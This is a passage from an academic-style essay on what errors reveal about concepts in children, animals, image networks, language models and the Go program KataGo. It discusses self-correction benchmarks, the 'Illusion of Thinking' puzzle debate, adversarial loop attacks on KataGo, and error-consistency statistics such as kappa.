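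These results make it less plausible that networks respond to something wholly foreign to human vision. "Gibbon" is still an error by the engineers' standard, because they wanted a network that labels animals as people do. Whether it is an error by the network's own standard may have no answer. An ordinary image network does not check its labels against anything after training, so it fails Allen's second condition. We can say that the network departs from our concept of a panda, but not that it has the same concept and misapplied it.

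### Whether language models notice their own wrong answers

A language model can at least continue after a wrong answer and correct it. One way to test for this, apart from scoring how often a model rejects its own examples of a concept, is to adapt the experiments on animals, as Ackerman (2025) did in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In one of his games, a model could either answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and like the rats, it had to choose before answering. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate. Ackerman found increasingly strong evidence of this ability in leading models released since early 2024, although it was limited and depended on the context. As with the rats, the main alternative explanation is that the model responds to something about the question, such as an obscure topic, rather than to its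 own confidence.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and recorded whether the model corrected it. Models often corrected the mistake in the user's message but not in their own answer. His measure of this gap, the "blind spot rate", averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models. When he added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the rate fell by 89.3 per cent.

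The models could therefore usually recognise the mistake, since they corrected it in someone else's text, but they did not apply the same standard to their own answers until prompted. Tsui suggests that this comes from their training examples, which mostly show correct answers and rarely show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. Models trained by reinforcement, with rewards for reaching the right result, did better. But the models had not made these mistakes themselves, because Tsui had inserted them into the answers. A mistake that comes from a model's own faulty rule could be harder for it to detect, because it might check the answer with the same rule. The pupil who answers 26 to 52 − 38 would find nothing wrong if she reworked the problem.

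## Errors that come from the test and not from the concept

A learner can have an ability and still fail a test of it. For example, a researcher who saw only the mistakes that Tsui's language models left in their own answers would have underestimated the models.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, what she knows of her language, from her *performance*, what she does with it on a given occasion. Most English speakers get lost in "The nurse the patient the doctor examined thanked smiled", though they can follow "The nurse the patient thanked smiled", which puts one clause inside another in the same way. Chomsky attributed such failures to limited memory, not to a gap in the speaker's grammar.

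Test performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Psychologists who study people watch for both cases, but according to the paper, researchers who study language models watch almost exclusively for undeserved success.

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines. He called for comparisons that allow for the constraints on each machine, which *Just aware enough* (2026) describes as "species-fair". An experimenter can give the machine human limits, for example by blurring its pictures, since people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze. She can also give people the machine's limits by making them choose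 from its list of labels, or she can adapt the task to each.

A pupil who can borrow might still get 52 − 38 wrong for reasons unrelated to borrowing. If her teacher asks the ambiguous question "What is the difference between 52 and 38?", she might answer that 52 is bigger. If she has to type her answer on an unfamiliar keypad, the typing is an *auxiliary demand*, something a test requires besides the ability the teacher wants to measure. The teacher might also allow only five seconds, forbid paper, or print a box with room for only one digit. Or the teacher might compare her with a class that had just worked through three examples.

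The teacher can change the test and see whether the error disappears. But an easier test, such as one with two printed answers to choose from, may let a pupil succeed without understanding the concept.

### Teddy bears, drawings and sticks

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested whether children understand that rearranging things does not change their number. An experimenter lays out two equal rows of counters, and the child agrees that they have the same number. The experimenter then spreads one row out and asks again. Many children under about six say the longer row has more.

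In *Conservation Accidents* (1974), James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected that the experimenter's behaviour was misleading the children. An adult who deliberately changes something and then repeats her question seems to be asking about the change. They tested 80 children aged four to six, and many more answered correctly when a "naughty" teddy bear disturbed the row, apparently by accident.

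But the teddy may also have distracted the children. In 1986 Chris Moore and Douglas Frye included trials in which a counter really was added or removed, and children did worse on these when the change seemed accidental. A child who ignores what the teddy does will say "the same", which is right only if the number has not changed. So some of the extra correct answers in the earlier experiment may not have come from understanding.

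A similar dispute concerns children's drawings of the Earth. For *Mental Models of the Earth* (1992), Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer asked 60 primary-school children to draw the Earth and the people on it, and to answer questions such as whether it has an edge. They classified 49 as consistently using one of a few models. Twelve, for example, seemed to think the Earth was a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside.

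Gavin Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki (2009), in *Mental Models or Methodological Artefacts?*, gave 484 adults either the original drawing task about the Earth or a clearer version. Many adults given the original produced the same drawings and answers as the children, but far fewer did with the clearer version. "The Earth" can mean a planet or the ground, and someone who has drawn a planet may not know how to add people to it at a sensible size.

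The adults' errors limit what we can infer from a child's drawing. If one in six people who know that the Earth is round would draw the hollow ball, a child who believes in a hollow Earth can be at most six times as likely to draw it as one who knows the Earth is round. The drawing is even weaker evidence if some children who believe in a hollow Earth would draw something else.

Children might still make the same drawings as adults for different reasons. Panagiotaki, Nobes and a colleague therefore gave both versions of the task to 127 six- and seven-year-olds, and the clearer version produced substantially more scientific answers. Vosniadou and her colleagues have objected to another of their critics' methods, in which children choose between ready-made answers. They argue that a child can recognise the answer adults approve of without understanding it. This objection applies less to the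 reworded task, because children still had to draw.

Using a stick can be an auxiliary demand for an ape in the trap-tube task. When Seed and her colleagues let eight chimpanzees move the food without a tool, all eight learned to avoid the trap. But only one then solved two further tasks that shared no visual cue, so the others may have learned only what a trap looks like. Having to use a stick had masked an ability to learn the task, though not necessarily an understanding of traps.

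### Instructions for people but not for models

Researchers have often tested language models under harder conditions than the people in the same comparison. In "The nurse that the patients near the door thank smiles", the last verb must agree with "nurse" despite the two other nouns in between. Earlier work suggested that models handle such nested sentences less reliably than people do, but Andrew Lampinen (2024) pointed out in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that the people had received instructions and training and the models had not.

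Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, far less than the training people had received. The models did better than the people and handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models the pattern instead of just showing what the task was, but the same is true of the people's training. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

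*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. To answer the question, the model also has to understand what "grammatical" means. Models scored lower on the more demanding tests, and the gap was wider for models with fewer parameters and less training. A demanding test may therefore exaggerate how much more large models know than small ones.

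The same approach can help with a model that has not been trained to answer questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on false-belief tests, which measure the ability to predict what someone with mistaken information will think or do. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to a wrong one.

Buckner thinks comparisons are also often unfair because critics compare machines with an idealised human, an error he calls "anthropofabulation". *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) argues that people often fall short of the standards critics set for machines. A child who plays with a toy for a few minutes sees it from hundreds of angles, so it is misleading to count that as a single example when making the common complaint that image networks need far more examples than children do.

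Measuring people helps, but their scores still reflect only performance. *H-ARC* (2024), which reports how well people solve a set of abstract puzzles, cautions that its averages describe internet workers paid at a particular rate. Different pay or tighter time limits might have changed those averages. Buckner's charge that critics idealise people does not excuse a failure on a test that ordinary people pass under the same conditions.

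### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a much-publicised argument about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested these models on four puzzles that could gradually be made harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

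Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder. When the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. They concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

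Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the test. Models had sometimes stopped partway through a long Tower of Hanoi solution and written that they were keeping the answer short. Some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, this is impossible for six or more pairs. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi moves for 15 disks, and they did very well, although he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

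The objection that some versions of River Crossing were impossible was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those versions. But the models they tested had mostly failed with only three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen's own corrected estimate gives the models enough room to write out the solution for 12 or 13 disks, yet most failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues report that on eight disks the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that was only shortening its output to save space should have produced a shorter list of correct moves.

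Lawsen's programs show that the models could state the procedure, but not that they could follow it. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online, so a model could have reproduced one from memory. However, a model that knows the procedure but occasionally makes a mistake can still fail a long puzzle, because a single wrong move makes the whole solution wrong.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested whether slips could explain the collapse. They gave models a rule that determined every move and relabelled ten disks at random, so a memorised solution would not help. The models' accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased. If each move had the same independent chance r of going wrong, the probability of getting all c moves right would be (1 − r)ᶜ, but this formula fitted the results poorly.

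Raju and Netrapalli proposed instead that tiny inaccuracies in how a model weighs earlier parts of the text accumulate until it gives a wrong answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and q, which is roughly the number of different ways the answer can go wrong. When q is 2, the probability of a fully correct answer is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares the two formulas, using invented rates of 0.005 for independent slips and 0.0001 for accumulating noise.

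| Number of moves | All correct, independent slips | All correct, accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 61% | 63% |
| 255 | 28% | 14% |
| 1,023 | 0.6% | 1% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays near 100 per cent for short tasks and then drops sharply as tasks get longer, which could look like a sudden loss of understanding. The formula fitted most results well across eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. Ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, and fitted only after the prompt forced the model to use a particular method. Without that instruction, the model may have switched methods for numbers of different lengths. The good fit elsewhere supports accumulating noise as the explanation, but other mechanisms might produce a similar curve.

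These slips can happen even when the model doesn't choose words at random. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when they removed that randomness, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles instead of 18.2 per cent. Without randomness, a model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, but small inaccuracies can still make it go wrong at unpredictable points in different puzzles.

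Later reruns changed the test in different ways:

- Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed at around eight disks. It solved River Crossing with up to 100 pairs, but with a boat for four, which makes the puzzle much easier. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.
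- Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, used software to keep track of the disks and block illegal moves. The models failed even sooner, often by going round in loops. But this part of the study used the ordinary versions of two models, not their reasoning versions, and relied on single runs.
- *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the work into tiny separate steps and takes votes on them. It solved a puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake.

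The million-move solution suggests that models can make the individual moves, and that much of the difficulty is in carrying out a long sequence of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) identifies one reason, which it calls self-conditioning. A model is more likely to make new mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts can also help to distinguish slips from systematic errors. If a model gets a move wrong 8 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority of nine attempts will be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If it makes the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong 73 per cent of the time, and adding more attempts will increase that error rate.

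In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave the model o4-mini the strategy for each puzzle and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8 per cent on any step. In Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of coloured pieces have to swap places, it got most steps right but failed more than half the time on a few. On the largest version tested, with 13 pieces of each colour, it never solved the puzzle with voting alone, but it succeeded in 76 per cent of runs when it also planned eight moves ahead at the difficult steps.

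The collapse in accuracy therefore seems to have had different causes in the two puzzles. The errors in the Tower of Hanoi look mostly like slips, while some of those in Checkers Jumping were systematic. Planning ahead corrected many of the systematic errors, so even these do not necessarily mean that the model lacked the rule. Pushkin and Abbé also found that the difficult steps were largely different for different models, so the positions themselves probably did not cause the errors.

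### Go programs and groups that form a loop

Some failures are much harder to blame on the test. In the game of Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when it no longer touches any empty point. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. When it searches for about 64 "visits", or steps of look-ahead, per move, it plays better than any human.

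*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker was a weak player in general, but it exploited KataGo's poor judgement of groups that form a closed loop. It won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move, according to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

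The test itself does not explain KataGo's errors well. The rules of Go are clear, and KataGo only had to choose moves, as it had in training. Lack of time does not explain the weakness either, since it persisted even at ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit it without a computer. Yet Tseng and colleagues report that amateurs can easily learn to recognise these loops, and that people can readily teach a novice to defend against the attack.

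KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions that already contained loops. KataGo then defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the repaired versions. They also tried their own repair, in which attacker and defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The table gives the results for attacks that used loops, including a figure from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*.

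| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on loops | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on loops | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on more loops | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

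More search helped the December 2023 version but did not remove the weakness. The researchers also tried a vision transformer in place of KataGo's type of network, and loops defeated it too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that learns only from games against itself may rarely meet such positions. The network may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by a shortcut that works for almost all groups but fails when the stones form a loop.

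The new attackers were in effect a transfer test. KataGo had learned to handle the loops in its training games, but not variations that people find no harder. KataGo's developer confirmed in a discussion of *Beyond the Board* that two of the later attacks still relied on loops, although they looked different. This is good evidence that KataGo lacked a general concept of when a looped group is safe, even though it played the rest of the game better than any person.

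Nobody can train an attacker on millions of games against a fixed copy of a human player, so people may have similar weaknesses that no one has found. This is a fair reason not to conclude that people are more robust in general, but the difference in testing does not explain why KataGo fails in positions that amateurs can handle.

Limited search more easily explains another weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it became less effective than the loop attacks as KataGo searched further. As of the 2024 paper, none of the three repairs had withstood newly trained attackers, and Tseng and colleagues thought a robust program would probably need significant design changes.

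### Checks to make before blaming the concept

A researcher can rule out many performance causes before she attributes an error to a faulty or missing concept:

1. Check that the item has a correct answer and that the learner has enough information to reach it.
2. Give the test to learners who are known to have the concept. If they make the same error, reword the question or change the task.
3. Replace the tool, answer format or vocabulary with one the learner can already use.
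4. Allow more time, memory and space, and note where the first error occurs. An error that comes long before the limit probably has another cause.
5. Give people and machines equivalent instructions, examples and practice.
6. Repeat the item and try close variants, to tell slips from systematic errors.
7. Include items that a learner without the concept would fail even on the easier test, such as a row from which the teddy has really taken a counter.

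*Just aware enough* cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin under which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A researcher should decide before testing which conditions make the test fair, because if she can add another condition after every failure, no failure will ever count against the model.

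## Measuring whether people, monkeys and networks make the same errors

Once a researcher has a fair test, she can check whether two learners get the same items wrong. If their errors come from what they have learned, and they have learned the same thing, they should share more errors than two unrelated learners would. But even unrelated learners share some errors by chance. If each gets 10 of the same 100 photographs wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the second should miss about one in ten of the photographs that the first missed, so they should share about one error.

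### Agreement beyond chance

Error consistency corrects for these accidents. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and medical researchers use to find out how well two raters agree. Call the learners' accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their errors are independent, both will be right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement to expect by chance is therefore:

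c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items on which both learners are right or both are wrong. Error consistency, or kappa (κ), is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two learners that each miss 10 photographs in 100, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The table gives kappa for different numbers of shared misses.

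| Both wrong | Only one wrong | Both right | c_obs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 18 | 81 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 1.00 | 1 |

Learners that share five misses agree on 90 of the 100 photographs, but mostly because each is usually right, so their kappa is only 0.44. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa by supposing that one learner copies the other's answers to some of the photographs and answers the rest independently, with the same accuracy. Kappa is then the share of answers it copies, so 0.44 means the learners' answers overlap as much as if one had copied 44 per cent of them from the other.

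This reading fails if the learners differ in accuracy, because the difference lowers the maximum possible kappa. Suppose one learner gets 90 of 100 photographs right and the other gets 50. Exactly one of them is right on at least 40 photographs, so c_obs is at most 0.6. Since c_exp is 0.5, kappa cannot exceed 0.2, even if the weaker learner also misses every photograph that the better one misses.

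### By category or by image

Kappa compares learners item by item, whereas a confusion matrix pools all the items in a category, and the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a person and a network see the same 50 photographs of dogs and each get ten wrong. The person mistakes all ten of hers for wolves. The table shows three possible sets of errors for the network.

| Dogs the network gets wrong | What it calls them | Confusion matrices | Kappa |
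|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten | Wolves | Identical | 1 |
| Ten others | Wolves | Identical | −0.25 |
| The same ten | Cats | Different | 1 |

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) made both kinds of comparison in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*. They collected more than a million responses from 1,472 people and five macaques, who had to choose which of two objects a picture had shown. The 2,400 pictures covered 24 objects. People, monkeys and image networks had similar patterns of confusion when compared by object. When compared by image, the networks differed from both people and monkeys, because they did not predict which pictures of an object the primates would find hard.

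These results are compatible. A dog resembles a wolf in outline, fur and colour, so learners that rely on different features can all confuse the two. The feature a learner uses has more influence on which dogs it mistakes for wolves. A learner that relies on fur should misclassify dogs with unusual coats, while one that relies on outline should misclassify dogs standing at odd angles. That learners confuse the same categories is therefore weak evidence that they use the same rule, and agreement on individual images is a stricter test.

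Rajalingham's group pooled the answers of many people before comparing them with those of monkeys and networks. Pooling averages out individual slips, but it can hide differences between people. Geirhos and colleagues instead compared each person with each network, one picture at a time.

### Networks that agree with one another

The 2020 study used answers from experiments in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures, each combining the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. An answer to one of these counted as correct if it matched the shape. Sixteen standard image networks classified the same pictures. All had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

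The networks agreed with one another even more than people did. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Kappa between networks and people was close to zero for the line drawings and the cue-conflict pictures. Newer networks were no closer to people on these pictures than AlexNet, which dates from 2012.

The study also included CORnet-S, a network that other researchers had designed to resemble the primate visual system and described as the best current model of it. CORnet-S did well on the error comparison that Rajalingham's group had devised, but its kappas on the cue-conflict pictures were almost the same as those of ResNet-50, a standard network.

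| Pair compared on cue-conflict pictures | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person (average) | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person (average) | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person (average) | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies. The conclusion is reasonable, but kappa supports it less than it appears to in the table. People got 77.5 per cent of the cue-conflict pictures right on average, and ResNet-50 got 18 per cent. With accuracies that far apart, kappa cannot exceed about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half the possible maximum. Two people, or two networks, have similar accuracies, so kappa is not limited in this way when comparing them. The best evidence of different strategies on these pictures is the difference in accuracy, because networks that get so few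 right when texture and shape conflict are evidently not relying on shape as people do.

The silhouette results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Networks that did better on ImageNet also agreed more with people on silhouettes, perhaps because they had learned something closer to what people know. But the networks with the lowest ImageNet scores also tended to do badly on silhouettes, and the highest kappa a network can reach rises as its accuracy gets closer to people's. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were about equally accurate, but both got around 96 per cent right, which leaves few errors to compare.

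### Larger training sets and captions

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 responses from 90 people to 17 sets of unusual or degraded pictures, including sketches, blurred photographs and photographs with added noise. They compared these responses with those of 52 networks, some trained on about a million images and others on up to nearly a billion.

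By then the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the picture sets. They still made different errors from people, although the gap in kappa had narrowed in some cases. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures), people were more accurate than most networks, and the more accurate networks made errors more like people's. On the other 12 sets, where networks often outdid people, the more accurate networks' errors were no more like people's than those of the less accurate ones.

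The limit on kappa may explain part of this split. Improving a network that is less accurate than people brings its accuracy closer to theirs and raises the maximum kappa, while improving one that is already more accurate widens the gap and lowers the maximum. Klein and colleagues warn that a network can seem less like people simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web, made errors that were among the closest to people's. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images, made errors much less like people's, so the number of images can't fully explain the difference. The text may explain part of it, but Noisy Student was also far more accurate than people overall, which alone would lower its kappa. When the researchers trained a different kind of network with CLIP's method, it did badly on the unusual pictures, so learning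 from text was not sufficient on its own.

Most of the 52 networks agreed closely with one another, whatever their design. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar pictures find the same shortcuts. If so, two networks of the same design trained on very different pictures should agree less than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures. The researchers found evidence of this. Agreement between networks may therefore reflect their training pictures more than how they work.

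Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regrouped the pictures in the 2021 data by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy, because a given amount of blur and a given amount of noise may not be equally hard for people. They left out the most severe distortions, on which people did no better than guessing. People hardly agree with one another about such pictures, so a network's failure to agree with them would be uninformative.

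They then divided each network's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, were the most consistently like people across mild and severe distortions. Among networks trained only on pictures, older convolutional networks were more like people than newer transformers were when distortion was mild, but less like people when it was severe. No network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another. All the vision-language models in the study belong to the CLIP and BLIP families, so the results may not hold for current chatbots that can discuss pictures.

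Xu and colleagues also measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two learners give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Unlike kappa, it distinguishes calling a dog a wolf from calling it a cat. With mild distortion, several networks came close to people on this measure. Some distorted pictures seem to resemble a specific other thing, which misleads both people and networks. With low contrast, however, people agreed strongly on which pictures they could recognise, but much less on what the others might be. A researcher using only kappa would have found high agreement and missed how much the wrong answers varied.

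### How much a few errors can change

In the example of two learners that each miss 10 photographs, one more shared miss raises kappa from 0.44 to 0.56, and one fewer lowers it to 0.33. Averaging kappa over many pictures and people gives a steadier estimate, but it can still be too imprecise. When Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of learners with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures. That is roughly the size of the difference between people and networks in the 2021 study.

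The problem is worst when learners are nearly perfect. If only one learner makes errors, kappa is 0 however many it makes, and if neither makes any, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Wrong labels also matter more when real errors are rare. Geirhos and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong. Two learners that always recognised the object would both be marked wrong on those pictures, so their kappa would be 1 although neither had made a mistake.

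A kappa can be based on little evidence, as a study of mental rotation shows. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked people in virtual reality whether two objects made of cubes were the same or mirror images. They built a network that did the task in a similar way, turning one object in steps until the two could be compared. On average, the network used about as many turns as people did. To compare errors, the researchers combined people's answers into two groups that had seen the same 550 trials. Both groups and the network got about 95 per cent right, which left few errors to compare.

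Kappa was only 0.163 between the two groups of people, and 0.01 and 0.08 between the network and each group. The researchers concluded that the network did not capture people's errors. From the published accuracies, one can calculate how many errors each pair shared.

| Pair compared | Errors made by each | Errors shared by chance | Errors shared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human group 1 and human group 2 | 21 and 29 | 1.1 | 5 | 0.163 |
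| Network and human group 1 | 21 and 21 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Network and human group 2 | 21 and 29 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.08 |

If the network had shared two more errors with the second group, it would have agreed with that group as well as the first group did. These results therefore cannot show whether the network makes errors on the same items as people. Each item had only two possible answers, so there was only one way to get it wrong, and comparing the wrong answers adds no information.

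Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each learner, and pictures hard enough to bring accuracy down to about 75 per cent. When they added confidence intervals to the 2021 results, people still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them, but most of the differences between networks were within the margin of error. A version of CLIP came first, but each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. They found similar uncertainty in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the primate brain and primate behaviour, where any of the top ten networks on error consistency could have been the second best. Most of these comparisons therefore had too little data to show that one network makes more humanlike errors than another.

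### Whether a shared strategy requires shared errors

Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. They argue that learners with the same strategy should find the same items easy and the same items hard, so a kappa of zero implies different strategies. But different strategies can also produce the same results, as with Quicksort and Mergesort, their example of two procedures that sort a list in different ways but always produce the same output.

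That inference fails if the errors are slips. Two pupils who both know how to borrow, but who each slip on a random 5 per cent of subtractions, use the same procedure, yet their kappa would be about 0. Slips also reduce agreement between learners that share a faulty rule. Suppose that a rule gives the wrong answer for the same 10 of 100 photographs, and that people who follow it also slip at random on one in nine of the other 90, so each gets 80 right. Two of them will share about 11 misses, ten because of the rule and one by accident, which gives a kappa of 0.44.

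In this example, a network that followed the rule without slipping would get 90 photographs right and share 10 misses with each person, for a kappa of 0.62. It would agree with people better than they agree with one another. We should expect this pattern if networks used people's strategy and slipped less, but the studies of image networks mostly found the opposite. Comparing how well networks agree with people and how well people agree with one another therefore gives better evidence of different strategies than a low kappa alone.

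Agreement between people is an imperfect measure of how often they slip, because it also falls when they use different strategies. In the mental rotation study, a kappa of 0.163 could mean that people made careless errors on different items, or that some of them compared the objects in another way. Showing each person the same items twice would help to separate these explanations. If people agreed with their own earlier answers no better than with other people's, slips would probably account for most of the disagreement. If they agreed with themselves much better, their errors would be systematic but would differ from person to person.

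### Errors that language models share

Language models, like image networks, tend to agree with one another in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It covered 349 models in one collection of results and 71 in another. Agreement was substantial, and it was higher between models with the same developer, the same underlying design or a similar size.

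In the most surprising case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer each got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those questions. If each question had four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The researchers knew of no published link between the two models, but independent learning is a poor explanation for such a close match. One model may derive from the other, or both may derive from a common source.

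More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. They may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text. But some of their answers will be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong, and we should expect good models to agree on those questions because they are right. Either way, agreement between several models is weaker evidence for an answer than it would be if they had learned independently, and a vote among them would not correct the errors they share.

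*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar agreement in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the estimate minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training text, similar training on people's ratings, and similar designs as possible causes.

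However, unlike kappa, this correlation does not correct for chance. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would each have an error of −0.5 when the event happened and +0.5 when it did not. Their errors would be perfectly correlated, even though neither had any beliefs about the events. Some of the correlation between the three models must therefore come from the outcomes they all faced, and the figures alone are not enough to work out how much shared training could explain.

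In 2025, Goel and colleagues proposed a variant of kappa for multiple-choice questions. As Klein and colleagues describe it, the variant compares which answers the models chose, right or wrong, instead of whether each was right, and adjusts the agreement expected by chance to the models' accuracies. It would still count models as similar if they agreed for reasons unrelated to the subject of the questions.

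Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such reasons. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge should tend to fail together on all the questions that require it. Ali found no detectable grouping of errors when a single model's answers were drawn independently. Groups appeared when all the questions in one run shared the same random seed, which determines a model's chance choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. A researcher could easily have mistaken these groups for evidence of gaps in the model's knowledge.

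Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, moving the answer beside A to B, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. This pattern came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. To remove lucky guesses, he then gave a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly in every rotation. The remaining pattern was barely significant, and he traced it to the same small model and two pairs of near-duplicate models.

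Ali's results do not contradict the high agreement between pairs of models, because he was looking for groups of questions that tend to be missed together, not for matching answers. But two models that share no misconception will often give the same wrong answer if they both favor the same letter, such as A, when they don't know the answer. Rotating the options would reveal this, since a model with a misconception should keep choosing the same wrong answer when that answer moves to another letter.

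## The same errors from different mechanisms

Even when a learner's errors match one rule's predictions, as premise 3 requires, something else may predict them equally well, contrary to premise 4. Linguists and psychologists have argued since 1986 over an apparent example, a small neural network that produced past tenses such as "catched" although nobody had given it a rule for forming them.

### A network without rules

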